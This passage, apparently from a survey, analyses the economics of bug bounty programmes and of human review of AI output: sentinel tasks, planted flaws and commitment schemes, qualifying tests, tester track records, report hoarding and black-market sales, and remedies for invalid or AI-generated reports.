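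*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes earlier work on the problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. They conclude that a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models reviewers who pay less attention as the AI improves, so the reviewer and a better AI can together produce worse results.

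Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that does not change the AI. With probability *ρ*, the buyer replaces the AI's output with a deliberate error that the buyer already knows how to correct, and pays a bonus *b* if the reviewer corrects it. They call these items sentinel tasks. A risk-neutral reviewer chooses the effort at which *ρb* times the extra chance of catching an error equals the extra cost of effort. The AI's own error rate does not appear in this condition. In the constructed example, the reviewer's effort is *ρb*, so making a tenth of the items sentinels and paying $8 for each correction again produces an effort of 0.8. The expected payment is 64 cents an item, compared with about $80 before.

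A bounty on the AI's real errors would cost the same on average, because the buyer would have to offer $80 per corrected error instead of $8 but would pay it a tenth as often. With sentinels, the buyer promises a smaller payment and knows the right answers in advance, but a tenth of the reviewer's work covers items from which the buyer learns nothing new.

In simulations with survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues find that their method, which also selects the items to send to reviewers, cuts the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70 to 80%. The simulated reviewers behave as the theory assumes, so these figures provide little evidence of how real people would respond. The method still beat the alternatives when the simulated reviewers responded only 25 to 75% as strongly as the buyer expected. The model does not address hidden skill because all its reviewers have the same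 ability.

### One planted flaw is enough

In a bounty programme, the buyer can plant a flaw in the product and offer a prize for finding it. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach and colleagues add planted flaws to their contest model. The buyer chooses how hard each one is to find and has a budget that caps the total of all prizes promised.

Each dollar of promised prize money attracts testers more strongly when it is offered for a planted flaw than for a real one. A tester wins the prize for a real flaw only if the flaw exists, the tester finds it and no rival wins the prize instead. A planted flaw certainly exists, and the buyer can make it so easy to find that everyone who searches finds it.

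Planted flaws have no value of their own, so their prizes matter only for how much they add to a searcher's expected earnings. Each promised dollar adds the most when it is offered for the easiest planted flaw. One planted flaw is therefore enough, because a buyer who has planted several can move all the prize money for them to the easiest one and keep the same testers searching without promising any more.

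The only benefit of planting flaws is that it lets a buyer with a limited budget attract more searchers. It doesn't make the search cheaper, because searchers must still receive, on average, the amount that makes the marginal tester break even, however the buyer divides the money between flaws. Gersbach and colleagues prove that planting helps exactly when the buyer wants a higher threshold than the budget can achieve through prizes for real flaws alone.

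Their example uses the same numbers as the two-tester example in the previous section, with amounts in units of $10,000. The buyer's preferred threshold is 2/9, which requires a prize of 16/17 for the real flaw. Suppose the budget is only 1/2, or $5,000.

| | Real flaw only | With a planted flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 4/33 | 2/9 |
| Chance of finding an existing flaw | 12% | 21% |
| Buyer's expected payment | $294 | $988 |
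| Buyer's expected profit | 32/363 ($882) | 1/9 ($1,111) |

The buyer promises no more than before but expects to pay over three times as much, and the extra discoveries are worth more than the added payment.

The paper's suggested prizes for achieving this, 4/14 for the real flaw and 3/14 for the planted one, contain an error. With a planted flaw that every searcher finds, a searcher expects *v*(1/4 − *c*/16) from a prize *v* for the real flaw and *v*ₐ(1 − *c*/2) from a prize *v*ₐ for the planted one. At the threshold these must add up to *c*. Setting *c* = 2/9 gives

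17*v* + 64*v*ₐ = 16.

The paper's prizes make the left side about 18.6. They attract too many testers, with a threshold of 16/63 and a profit of 16/147, or $1,088. To use the whole budget, a buyer should instead promise 16/47 (about $3,400) for the real flaw and 15/94 (about $1,600) for the planted one. These prizes add up to 1/2 and satisfy the equation, so the claimed profit of 1/9 is right. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) also issued the paper as a discussion paper, *Artificial Bugs for Bug Bounty*, and readers should check the prizes in the version they use.

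Another solution to the equation is to pay nothing for the real flaw and 1/4 for the planted one. This works just as well in the model, because a single search covers both flaws and testers report a real one for free. Real testers, however, might stop once they found the planted flaw. Suppose a quick look costs $100 and always finds it, while a full search costs $1,000. A $1,000 prize for the planted flaw would then pay for many quick looks and no full searches. A planted flaw should therefore be hard to find without doing the work that would uncover real ones, and the real ones still need a bounty.

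### When planting helps

Planting is most useful when flaws are valuable or the budget is small. In the example, where the flaw is worth $20,000, planting helps if the budget is below about $9,400. If the flaw were worth $40,000, the buyer would want more searching, and planting would help with a budget below about $17,800.

Gersbach and colleagues also say that planting helps when real flaws are likely to exist, but in their example it helps over a slightly wider range of budgets when flaws are rarer. Planting helps there if the budget is below 8/(8 + *μ*), which rises from 0.89 for a flaw that certainly exists to almost 1 for a very rare one. The limit changes little because a buyer wants fewer searches for a rarer flaw of the same value, and some testers in the example have costs close to zero and will search for very little pay. If every search had a substantial minimum cost, the 1/*μ*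 problem would return in full.

The paper's example of a large public programme has such a minimum. The cheapest search costs 1, the flaw is worth 10, the budget is 5, and *μ* and *q* are both 1/2. By the paper's equations, prizes for the real flaw alone attract 0.93 searchers on average, who find an existing flaw 37% of the time. With a planted flaw, the buyer can afford the preferred 1.83 searchers, and the discovery rate rises to 60%.

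Planting flaws can also reduce information rents. Skilled testers earned a rent in the one-flaw example because the buyer could pay only when a tester found the flaw. Suppose the buyer instead pays $1,000 for reporting a planted flaw that every full search uncovers and no shortcut does. The report would prove that the tester had done a full search, so both kinds of tester would just cover their costs and earn no rent. If the planted flaw were as hard to find as the real one, the buyer would have to offer $5,000 again, and skilled testers would again earn a rent.

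### Proving where a flaw came from

If a buyer offers $3,400 for a real flaw and $1,600 for a planted one, it could save $1,800 by claiming that a real flaw was planted. It could also announce that it has planted a flaw when it hasn't, to attract searchers for free. Gersbach and colleagues describe several ways to prevent this.

- **A trusted party.** Before the search, the buyer encrypts the original code and the altered code and sends both to every tester. A trusted party, perhaps the bounty platform, releases the keys when the search ends. A notary's written statement would be a low-tech version.
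- **A sealed commitment.** The buyer publishes a string of characters computed from the altered code. The string reveals nothing about the flaw, but the buyer cannot later match it to different code. After the search, the buyer reveals the code and anyone can check it against the string. This needs no third party.
- **A zero-knowledge proof.** The buyer proves mathematically that the product contains a flaw without revealing where it is or how it works. Testers can check this before they start, whereas the other cryptographic methods let them check only at the end. It is also the hardest to carry out, because the tools struggle with flaws that take many steps to trigger. The buyer can make this easier by planting a flaw that suits the tools.

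A sealed commitment shows that the buyer knew about the flaw before the search. It doesn't show that the buyer created the flaw, but this matters little. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* considers inserting known flaws and finds that it can be best to insert one only with some probability, because the buyer saves on prizes. Testers would need to trust the random draw that decides whether a flaw is inserted, so either a trusted party has to make the draw or the buyer has to use a public source of random numbers.

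A sealed commitment seems the most practical choice for most buyers. A buyer who cannot open it at the end should owe the full bounty for every valid report.

### What planted flaws measure

The buyer can also use planted flaws to estimate how many people are searching. If a full search uncovers a planted flaw half the time and 12 testers report it, about 24 people probably searched. The estimate works only if everyone who finds the flaw has a reason to report it. If only the first finder is paid, later finders have no reason to report once they know that somebody has won. A small payment to each finder would fix that but create some risk of cheating. Gersbach and colleagues suggest using planted flaws as milestones, so that the buyer can also see how far testers have got.

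They also propose treating the discovery of a planted flaw as a badge of skill and reading badge holders' reports first. How well the badge indicates skill depends on the flaw's difficulty. Finding a flaw that every searcher finds is good evidence of effort but no evidence of skill. Suppose that skilled testers find the planted flaw with probability 0.6 and unskilled ones with probability 0.2, and that half of all testers are skilled. Then a tester who finds it has a 75% chance of being skilled, and one who searches but misses it has a 33% chance. So measuring skill takes several harder planted flaws, although one easy one is enough to attract searchers.

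A miss could also mean that the tester never looked, which a buyer can check by logging the tester's activity. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) logs the activity of an AI reviewer that checks drafts of financial briefs. Some drafts contain one planted error, such as transposed digits or another company's figure. The reviewer can look up one line of a company's statement at a time, and nine lookups cover every line. The experimenters use the number of lookups to measure how much checking it did. Similarly, a buyer running a bounty programme could log requests to a test copy of the product.

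### Planted flaws and real ones

A tester who is good at finding planted flaws may be no good at finding real ones. Software researchers have met this problem when evaluating fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding a product many unusual inputs. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that automatically inserted flaws may use odd variable names or fit poorly with the logic of the surrounding program. A human tester could learn to spot these signs too. Fuzzer evaluations therefore usually also report results on real programs.

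The way a buyer plants flaws can also favour some testers over others. According to *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019), a system called EvilCoder uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to choose where to insert flaws. The inserted flaws inherit that analysis's blind spots and may bias comparisons between other static analysis tools. A test made with one popular tool would probably inflate the scores of testers who own it. Developers had been scoring their tools on artificial vulnerabilities for years before *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) made what it describes as the first systematic comparison of artificial and real ones.

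All of this evidence concerns software tools. People's skill at finding planted flaws may transfer to real ones better or worse than a tool's does, since people can also guess which flaws the buyer would plant. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) defines a person's checking ability relative to one specified kind of error. By that definition, a high score on planted coding slips is evidence of skill at finding coding slips, and the buyer has to guess how well the tester would find mistakes in the product's design.

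One partial remedy is to reuse genuine flaws. Yin and colleagues recommend building sentinels from the AI's own past mistakes, since they don't look artificial. A software firm could put back flaws that it fixed without publishing the details. Yin and colleagues show that the disguise can be imperfect, because a reviewer's effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. Reviewers stop checking the rest only when they can identify every sentinel before doing any work.

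### Qualifying tests

A buyer can also use planted flaws to decide whom to admit. Suppose a qualifying test contains five planted flaws, and applicants must find at least three to pass. The search required to take the test costs $1,000. Skilled testers find each flaw with probability 0.6 and unskilled ones with probability 0.2, independently. The test passes 68% of skilled applicants and 6% of unskilled ones. If half the applicants are skilled, 92% of those who pass will be skilled. Lowering the pass mark to two would admit 91% of skilled applicants, but also 26% of unskilled ones.

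The test also discourages unskilled testers from applying if the buyer doesn't pay them for the time it takes. A skilled tester will then apply when a pass is worth at least about $1,500, but an unskilled tester will apply only when it is worth more than about $17,000.

Skilled newcomers bear the cost of the test, since they take it unpaid and, in this example, nearly a third of them fail. Those who cannot afford an unpaid week will not apply. The buyer could instead pay about $1,500 to everyone who passes. That would cover a skilled applicant's expected cost, while an unskilled applicant would earn $85 on average for $1,000 of work. In either case, the buyer has to leave skilled testers enough profit to make up for the test.

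The buyer also can't use the results to cut skilled testers' pay, because those testers would then fail the test on purpose. Good scores have to lead to better terms, such as access to private programmes or faster payment.

If testers know their own skill, a low bounty already keeps the unskilled ones away, so a test adds little. A test is more useful when people misjudge their own ability, when bad reports take a lot of work to check, or when the buyer can give only a few people access to a confidential product.

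### Track records and invitation lists

Judging testers by past results doesn't require newcomers to take a separate test, and the results concern real flaws. They also seem to vary a great deal between testers. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), drawing on a study of the bounty labour market, reports that a few testers make the most and the best submissions and earn most of the money. HackerOne was advertising more than 300,000 registered users at the time, so the number of sign-ups is a poor guide to how much skill is available.

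Track records are slow to build when flaws are rare. Suppose one product in ten has a flaw, and a tester searches ten products. With the same probabilities as before, a skilled tester has a 54% chance of finding nothing after spending $10,000, compared with 82% for an unskilled tester. An empty record therefore lowers the probability that a tester is skilled only from 50% to 40%. The buyer would learn far more from one search of a product with five planted flaws.

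A single buyer also sees few results. The security company Sophos received 13 unique and valid reports of flaws in its firewall in 2025 and paid $21,500 for them, according to its *Bug Bounties in the Mythos Era*. Thirteen reports are too few to rank a crowd of testers. Records pooled across a platform are larger, but they reflect hours worked and luck in being first as well as skill.

A tester's record can also become outdated. Gan and Gan describe an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI assistance. The study cannot show that lost skill caused the drop, but it is a reason to check whether testers still use the tools with which they earned their records. Airline pilots in the United States must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A platform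 could similarly give more weight to recent results.

Buyers often use track records to decide whom to invite to private programmes. This reduces triage work and limits access to the product, but it also gives testers who were lucky early a lasting advantage. Invited testers face fewer rivals and add to their records, while equally able newcomers have to compete in crowded public programmes. The list also yields fewer flaws over time as its members run out of new ones to find. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* finds that rising rewards do not make up for this, and recommends encouraging testers to enrol in new programmes and move between them, which a closed list prevents.

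Individual buyers have too little reason to try newcomers. A buyer who invites an unknown tester instead of a proven one can expect fewer findings now, and if the newcomer turns out to be good, every other buyer on the platform can see the result and invite them too. A platform is better placed to accept this loss because it serves all the buyers. It could run a paid test with planted flaws, let newcomers take it under a pseudonym, and require private programmes to keep a few places for people who pass.

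## Testers who can wait or sell elsewhere

A tester who finds a flaw doesn't have to report it to the buyer right away, or at all. They could sell it to a broker, use it in an attack, or keep it in the hope that the bounty will rise. The buyer can't easily detect this, because a tester who is withholding a flaw looks just like one who has found nothing.

### A race against attackers

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model honest testers and attackers who both search a product for severe flaws. The buyer first commits to a release date and to bounties for severe and minor flaws. Testers and attackers then choose how hard to search, and neither group switches roles. Only the first to find a severe flaw gains from it, because the buyer pays only for the first report and patches a flaw once somebody has exploited it.

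Each searcher's chance of being first is an equal share, adjusted up or down by the gap between their effort and the average effort of everyone else. In a constructed example, one tester and one attacker search for a severe flaw that certainly exists. Effort runs from 0 to 1, and effort *e* costs either of them $10,000 × *e*². If the tester's effort is *e* and the attacker's is *a*, the tester is first with probability ½ + ½(*e* − *a*). A successful attack earns the attacker $20,000 and costs the buyer $40,000.

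With a bounty of *b*, the tester's best effort is *b*/40,000. By the same reasoning, the attacker's best effort is 20,000/40,000 = ½. The attacker is therefore first with probability

¾ − *b*/80,000,

so each extra $1,000 of bounty lowers the attacker's chance by 1.25 percentage points. The attacker searches equally hard whatever the bounty, but loses more often because the tester searches harder. The best bounty for the buyer is $10,000. It cuts the attacker's chance from 75% to 62.5%, and the buyer's expected cost, including the bounty, from $30,000 to $28,750.

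If testers and attackers have the same cost of effort, the best bounty in general is

*b* = ½[*L* + *W* − *r* − *c*(*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1)/(*mμ*)].

Here *L* is the buyer's loss from an attack, *W* is the attacker's gain, and *r* is the value a tester places on recognition, such as public credit or leaderboard rank. There are *n* testers and *m* attackers, *μ* is the probability that a severe flaw remains at release, and *c* measures the cost of effort ($20,000 in the example). The bounty rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of *L* or *W*. Gal-Or and colleagues add that the best bounty would rise if AI tools made searching cheaper for attackers than for testers.

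Each dollar's worth of recognition lowers the buyer's best bounty by 50 cents. Recognition motivates a tester as much as the same amount of cash, so the buyer could cut the bounty by the full dollar and get the same effort. But each report would then cost the buyer less, which makes it worth having testers win the race more often. Cutting only 50 cents raises the tester's total reward by 50 cents. In the example, recognition worth $4,000 lowers the best bounty to $8,000 and raises the tester's chance of being first from 37.5% to 40%.

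In the race model, the best bounty falls as flaws become rarer, because testers will search a little for a small bounty and attackers also search less when flaws are rare. The minimum bounty for a lone tester instead rose in proportion to 1/*μ*, because it had to cover the fixed cost of a full search. If *μ* were 0.8 in the example, the best bounty would be $5,000, and at 2/3 or below the buyer would offer nothing.

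Bounties have a second benefit in the model. Without a programme, an honest finder might publish the flaw before the buyer has fixed it, but testers who want the bounty have to report privately. Together, the two benefits lead the buyer to release the product earlier. Gal-Or and colleagues caution that this may not happen if the buyer is slow to check reports and fix flaws. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) extends the model to platforms' measures against spam reports.

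The model predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. Its formula for the chance of being first gives the tester in the example a 25% chance even with no effort. It also assumes that someone always finds a severe flaw if one exists, so a bounty can change only who finds it.

One of the paper's results does not follow from its equations. Gal-Or and colleagues conclude that a private programme should invite fewer testers than there are attackers, because each extra invitation weakens everyone's incentive to search. For two attackers, their formula gives 0.78 testers. Suppose that an attack earns $40,000 and costs the buyer $100,000, with the same cost of effort as before. With the best bounty in each case, the buyer's expected cost falls from $80,000 with one tester to $66,250 with two. The formula is wrong because it treats the bounty as fixed, when the best bounty depends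 on the number of testers. A small private programme may still make sense for other reasons, such as having fewer reports to check.

### Testers who might misuse a flaw

In Zhou and Hui's model, testers differ in how much they could gain by misusing a flaw, and they report it only if the bounty is at least that much. The buyer also searches for the flaw.

A bounty then affects three groups differently. People with little to gain from misuse start searching for flaws because of the bounty. People with more to gain would have attacked the product, but now report what they find. People with the most to gain attack anyway. The buyer benefits because the first group searches for flaws and the second no longer attacks.

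Zhou and Hui find that a bounty programme is worthwhile if outsiders are sufficiently better than the buyer at finding flaws, or if enough would-be attackers would accept a bounty instead of attacking. The second reason can justify a programme even when outsiders are poor at finding flaws, and it would still apply if AI tools made buyers much better at searching their own products. Zhou and Hui suggest that it could explain why Alphabet and Meta, whose public products attract many casual hackers, embraced bounties, while Oracle, whose specialised business software attracts fewer, criticised them.

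The buyer offers everyone the same bounty, so a bounty high enough to prevent a sale to criminals overpays honest testers. In a hypothetical example, two honest testers would report a flaw for $1,000, and a third person would sell it to a criminal unless the bounty were at least $30,000. All three are equally likely to find it first, and a sale would cost the buyer $100,000. A $1,000 bounty would cost the buyer an average of $34,000, mostly from the risk of a sale, so a $30,000 bounty is better. With ten honest testers instead of two, the $1,000 bounty would cost an average of only $10,000, and the buyer would do better to accept the risk.

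This could explain why testers with good outside offers often complain of low pay. Zhou and Hui cite Uber, which paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it over a vulnerability, although its public programme listed a top reward of $10,000.

In this model, the best bounty rises or stays the same when an attack would cost the buyer more, when the number of committed attackers grows, or when the buyer is worse at finding flaws. A higher black-market price can lower the best bounty. In the example with two honest testers, the buyer should match the black-market price up to $34,000, but above that should cut the bounty to $1,000. This effect is absent from the race model because attackers there never accept a bounty, so a more valuable attack always raises the best bounty.

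Zhou and Hui prove that a bounty always makes misuse less likely overall, although it can lead committed attackers to search harder when the buyer responds to the bounty by searching less itself. Attackers then have a better chance of finding a flaw first.

A promise not to sue testers encourages honest testers, but it may also reduce the legal risk for attackers, since the two look alike while probing a product. Amazon reduces this problem by requiring testers to include account information in the traffic they send to its systems.

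These models treat a tester's willingness to misuse a flaw as fixed before the search starts, but real testers can be less decided. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) cites earlier research in which an ethical hacker said that an offer large enough to move their whole family was "an ethical debate for me".

### Waiting for a higher bounty

Buyers often raise bounties once testers have found the easy flaws. Microsoft, for example, raised the top award in one Windows programme from $15,000 to $50,000 in 2019. A tester who expects an increase may delay reporting a flaw, but risks losing the bounty to a rival who reports it first.

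In a hypothetical example, the bounty is $5,000 this month and rises to $8,000 next month. A tester has just found a flaw and has one rival, who will find it this month with probability *q* and report it at once. Waiting earns the tester (1 − *q*) × $8,000 on average, which is more than the $5,000 for reporting now if *q* is below 37.5%.

Now suppose that one tester is skilled and finds the flaw this month with probability 0.6, while the other is unskilled and finds it with probability 0.2. The skilled tester should wait, since waiting is worth at least 0.8 × $8,000 = $6,400. If the skilled tester were going to report at once, the unskilled one would have to hurry, because waiting would be worth only $3,200. But the unskilled tester can work out that the skilled one will wait, and so waits too. Even if they had to split the $8,000 when both found the flaw, waiting would be worth $5,600 to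 the unskilled tester.

*Inter-Temporal Reward Strategies in the Presence of Strategic Ethical Hackers* (Hou, Wang and Zeng, 2024) shows that both testers can be willing to report immediately only if the later bounty is no more than the first bounty divided by 1 − *q*, where *q* is the weaker tester's chance of finding the flaw in the first period. In the example, this limit is $5,000/0.8 = $6,250. A buyer who ignores hoarding may set the first bounty too low and the later one too high.

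Hou and colleagues recommend setting the later bounty exactly at this limit and say that both testers will then report at once. But their analysis shows that both waiting is also stable there, because a tester who expects the other to wait has no reason to hurry. In their model, each tester who waits receives the full later bounty unless the other has already reported, so any increase in the bounty could lead both to wait. If testers instead split the later bounty when both have found the flaw, the buyer in the example could rule out waiting by keeping that bounty below about $5,556.

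The paper also reports that a larger later bounty can make testers more likely to report at once. This happens in an equilibrium where each tester chooses randomly between reporting and waiting, with odds that leave the other indifferent between the two. If either became slightly more likely to report, the other would want to report for certain, so raising the later bounty is an unreliable way for a buyer to speed up reports.

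Competition discourages waiting more when many testers report promptly. If five rivals each have a 20% chance of finding the flaw this month, the chance that none of them reports it is only 33%, so the bounty would have to more than triple to make waiting worthwhile. Attackers make waiting riskier, since a flaw that somebody exploits will probably be patched before the bounty rises, but the paper leaves them out. Collaboration makes waiting safer, because two testers who work together no longer have to worry that the other will report first.

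### Rising, flat and falling bounties

Hou and colleagues conclude that a rising bounty costs the buyer less than a flat one. The table shows the lowest bounties that attract both a stronger and a weaker tester, if both report promptly. For the falling bounty, the later amount is just enough to keep both searching. The figures come from their formulas, using the costs and probabilities in their main example and taking the amounts as dollars.

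| Bounty | First period | Second period | Expected total payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | $274 | $312 | $165.40 |
| Flat | $293 | $293 | $165.60 |
| Falling | $417 | $176 | $166.70 |

The rising bounty saves only about 20 cents compared with the flat one, and only if testers don't wait for the increase. A flat bounty gives them no reason to wait, and a falling one penalises waiting but costs about a dollar more. On these numbers, a buyer who wants prompt reports has little reason to announce an increase in advance.

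A buyer may still need to raise the bounty later if testers lose interest. Raising it without notice reduces hoarding at first, but testers who have seen several increases will start to expect the next one.

### When the best testers have the best offers

In the one-flaw example with a single tester, a bounty of $1,667 was enough to recruit skilled testers, while unskilled ones needed $5,000.

Suppose a skilled tester could earn $2,600 elsewhere in the same time, while an unskilled tester has no other offer. Searching costs $1,000, so the skilled tester must expect to receive $3,600. Because the skilled tester has a 0.6 chance of finding the flaw, the bounty must be at least $6,000. Unskilled testers still need only $5,000, so a bounty between these amounts attracts only unskilled testers. At $6,000 both kinds search, but the unskilled tester expects to earn $200 above cost, while the skilled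 tester expects to do no better than in other work.

Gal-Or and colleagues include this effect in an extension where testers with more expertise have better outside opportunities. A higher bounty then attracts better testers and makes each tester search harder. A buyer who looks only at the number of participants could miss the improvement in skill, since cutting the bounty may remove a few experts from a large crowd.

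Outside offers for the flaw itself can also lead skilled testers to sell what they find instead of reporting it. Suppose a working exploit, which only skilled testers can write, sells for $20,000 to a broker or at auction. A skilled tester who doesn't mind selling will search regardless of the bounty, since a search is worth 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000 before costs. If the bounty is $6,000, this tester will sell what they find. The buyer of the testing receives no report and may take the silence as a sign that the product is sound.

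Matching the broker's price for every report would overpay testers who have no such offer. The buyer could instead pay $20,000 for a report with a working exploit and $5,000 for one without. Unskilled testers would still cover their costs, and skilled testers would have no financial reason to sell to the broker. Under a similar rule at Apple, a report with only a basic demonstration of the flaw can earn at most half the maximum reward. Zhou and Hui describe this rule as a way to pay different testers different amounts. It ties the larger payment to something the buyer can check, whereas a menu based on skill relies on what testers say about themselves. However, the product stays exposed while testers write exploits, unless they can report the flaw first and claim the rest of the reward later.

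## False and low-quality reports

In the models so far, anyone who submits a report has found a real flaw. Actual programmes also receive reports of flaws that don't exist, pose no risk or fall outside the rules. A buyer who pays only for valid reports owes no bounty for these, but has to check every report to see whether it is valid.

Suppose a tester thinks a suspected flaw has a 5% chance of being real. The bounty is $1,000 and writing a report costs $5, so submitting the suspicion unchecked earns $45 on average. If checking a report costs the buyer $100 and every report has the same 5% chance of being right, the buyer spends an average of $2,000 on checking for each real flaw it finds.

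AI tools have made reports much cheaper to write but not much cheaper to check. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, calculate the cost of a confirmed flaw by adding the costs of producing and checking candidate reports, then dividing by the number that turn out to be real. With the numbers above, a confirmed flaw costs ($5 + $100)/0.05 = $2,100. If an AI tool cut the cost of writing a report to 5 cents, the total would fall only to $2,001. But in a bounty programme the tester pays for the writing and the buyer pays for the checking, so the same saving would lower the chance of being right that a tester needs to make a report worthwhile from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20,000.

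In March 2026 the bounty platform Bugcrowd said that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, and that many of the new reports had thin evidence and templated text. According to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*, submissions to its competitor HackerOne rose by 76% in the year to March. The share that identified legitimate vulnerabilities stayed at 25%, so the number of invalid reports also rose by 76%.

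The share of valid reports varies widely between programmes. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions to its public programme, or 19%, though some of the rest were presumably duplicates. Wordfence (2025), which buys reports of flaws in WordPress software, validated more than 4,400 of about 5,100 submissions in its programme's first year.

Some senders may not want the bounty. Bugcrowd linked some accounts to security organisations that seemed to be sending vague reports and using Bugcrowd's verdicts to train AI systems. Rejections are useful to such senders, so refusing to pay for invalid reports doesn't discourage them.

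### The end of curl's bounty

The best-known bounty programme to end because of false and low-quality reports is that of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. The programme began in 2019. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, counted 81 flaws fixed through it and more than $90,000 in awards. He was already considering ending the rewards to protect his seven-person security team. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that the programme would stop on January 31, 2026.

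Reports then fell sharply, but the lack of a reward may not be the only reason, because curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. The move worked badly, partly because GitHub gave the team no way to publish invalid reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, said that curl would return to HackerOne on March 1, still without a bounty, and wondered whether the number of reports would rise again.

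By April, curl was receiving reports at a little over twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, described their quality as high, although most testers had used AI. The team confirmed one of seven reports that week. Many of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Ending the bounty removed one motive for careless reports, but it didn't keep the number of reports down for long. Better AI tools could explain both the higher volume and the higher quality.

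### Why testers don't check their own reports

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models this problem with a tester who divides their time between looking for possible flaws and checking the ones they have found. A fixed share of the possible flaws is real. The tester discards the ones they have disproved and reports the rest, including those they haven't checked.

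Under these assumptions, a tester who is paid only for valid reports never checks findings before submitting them. The tester reports every real flaw they find either way, so checking doesn't raise their income. It only removes invalid reports, which benefits only the buyer. Raising the bounty leads testers to search more, but they still don't check.

Laszka and colleagues compare three remedies for invalid reports. The first accepts reports only from testers whose past reports are accurate enough. The second caps the number of reports. The third, which they call a validation reward, charges testers for each invalid report and may also raise the bounty. A buyer could get a similar effect by lowering the bounty and adding a bonus for accuracy.

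In the paper's main example, a valid report is worth 10 to the buyer, any report costs 1 to check, and a fifth of possible flaws are real. The bounty is 2.07, the best choice without any remedy. The table gives totals for 100 identical testers. The improvements it implies match those in the paper, and the report counts follow from the paper's formulas.

| Policy | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Buyer's profit |
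| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28 | 114 | 83 |
| At least 74% of reports must be valid | 21 | 8 | 141 |
| At most 0.2 reports per tester | 19 | 1 | 129 |
| Fee of 0.18 per invalid report | 20 | 0 | 141 |

Each remedy reduces the number of valid reports by at least a quarter, because checking takes time and makes searching less rewarding. The buyer still gains a lot because nearly all the invalid reports disappear.

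The fee can be much smaller than the buyer's checking cost because these testers are good at checking. They begin to check at a fee of about 0.06 and check everything at about 0.17, at which point nobody pays the fee. (The paper's text gives 0.66 as the fee at which the buyer starts to gain, which seems to be a misplaced decimal point.)

The cap is the riskiest of the three. If it is too tight, testers search less, and the buyer can be worse off than with no cap. If it is too loose, it has little effect. The accuracy requirement and the fee work well over a wide range of values if the bounty is high enough to keep testers interested.

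The fee raises the buyer's profit more than the other policies when testers differ in how quickly they check their reports. Laszka and colleagues add a second group who search equally well but check much more slowly. With the best bounty for each policy, the accuracy requirement then improves the buyer's profit by 31%, the cap by 13% and the fee by 52%. The paper's formulas give a best fee of around 0.6, with a bounty of around 4. At those values, fast checkers check everything, while slow ones leave most of the checking to the buyer and pay for it through the fee. An accuracy requirement would force both groups to meet the same standard.

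However, the buyer needs a way to collect the fee. The buyer can deduct it from the earnings of established testers, but a newcomer has no earnings to deduct it from.

### Records, caps and demonstrations

HackerOne had introduced accuracy requirements and caps by 2016. According to its own figures, cited by Laszka and colleagues, these measures cut the share of invalid reports from 54% to about 25%. More platforms and buyers have since adopted similar rules.

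Some rules depend on a tester's record. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* reports that since July 2023 the platform Sherlock has withheld payouts from testers who have submitted too few valid reports or whose reports include too small a share of valid ones. The software project Node.js has gone further and blocks newcomers with no record.

Caps on reports often depend on testers' records too. Code4rena's *Submission limits* ties the number of reports a tester may submit to a score for past accuracy, called signal. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limits for MBB Programs* allows five open reports at a time but exempts testers with a proven record. Bugcrowd also rewards accuracy by letting trusted testers' reports skip part of the queue.

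Other buyers demand better evidence. GitHub's *Raising the bar* requires a working demonstration of what an attacker could do, and offers branded merchandise instead of cash for reports that lead to a fix but show no significant risk. Code4rena's *Submission guidelines* require runnable code for serious findings in many of its contests, except from testers whose signal is at least 0.4.

A tester can escape a ban or a poor record by opening a new account. Bugcrowd found people using several accounts to avoid penalties and spread out their reports, and therefore began requiring proof of identity for its managed bounty programmes in May 2026. This makes penalties harder to escape, but it also excludes skilled testers who need to remain anonymous.

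### Whom a deposit deters

A deposit works even on a new account because the tester pays before submitting. Some programmes on the platform Cantina require one. Cantina returns the deposit if the report is valid or out of scope, and keeps it if the report is low-effort or AI-generated.

In a hypothetical example, the deposit is $100 and writing a report costs $5. The platform keeps the deposit for every invalid report. Its reviewers mistake one valid report in ten for a careless one, and the tester who wrote it loses both the bounty and the deposit. The table shows what each tester expects to gain by submitting, not counting work already done.

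| Report | Bounty | Chance it is valid | Gain without deposit | Gain with deposit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked guess | $1,000 | 5% | $40 | −$55.50 |
| Better guess | $1,000 | 15% | $130 | $43.50 |
| Carefully checked flaw | $1,000 | 95% | $850 | $835.50 |
| Minor flaw, tester unsure | $100 | 50% | $40 | −$15 |

A report is worth submitting if the chance that reviewers accept it is more than

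(deposit + writing cost)/(bounty + deposit).

For a $1,000 bounty this is 9.5%, which deters wild guesses but hardly affects careful testers. For a $100 bounty it is 52.5%, so the deposit also deters honest testers who have found a minor flaw but aren't sure it qualifies. Cantina's refund for out-of-scope reports protects some of these testers, as long as its reviewers can tell honest mistakes from careless ones.

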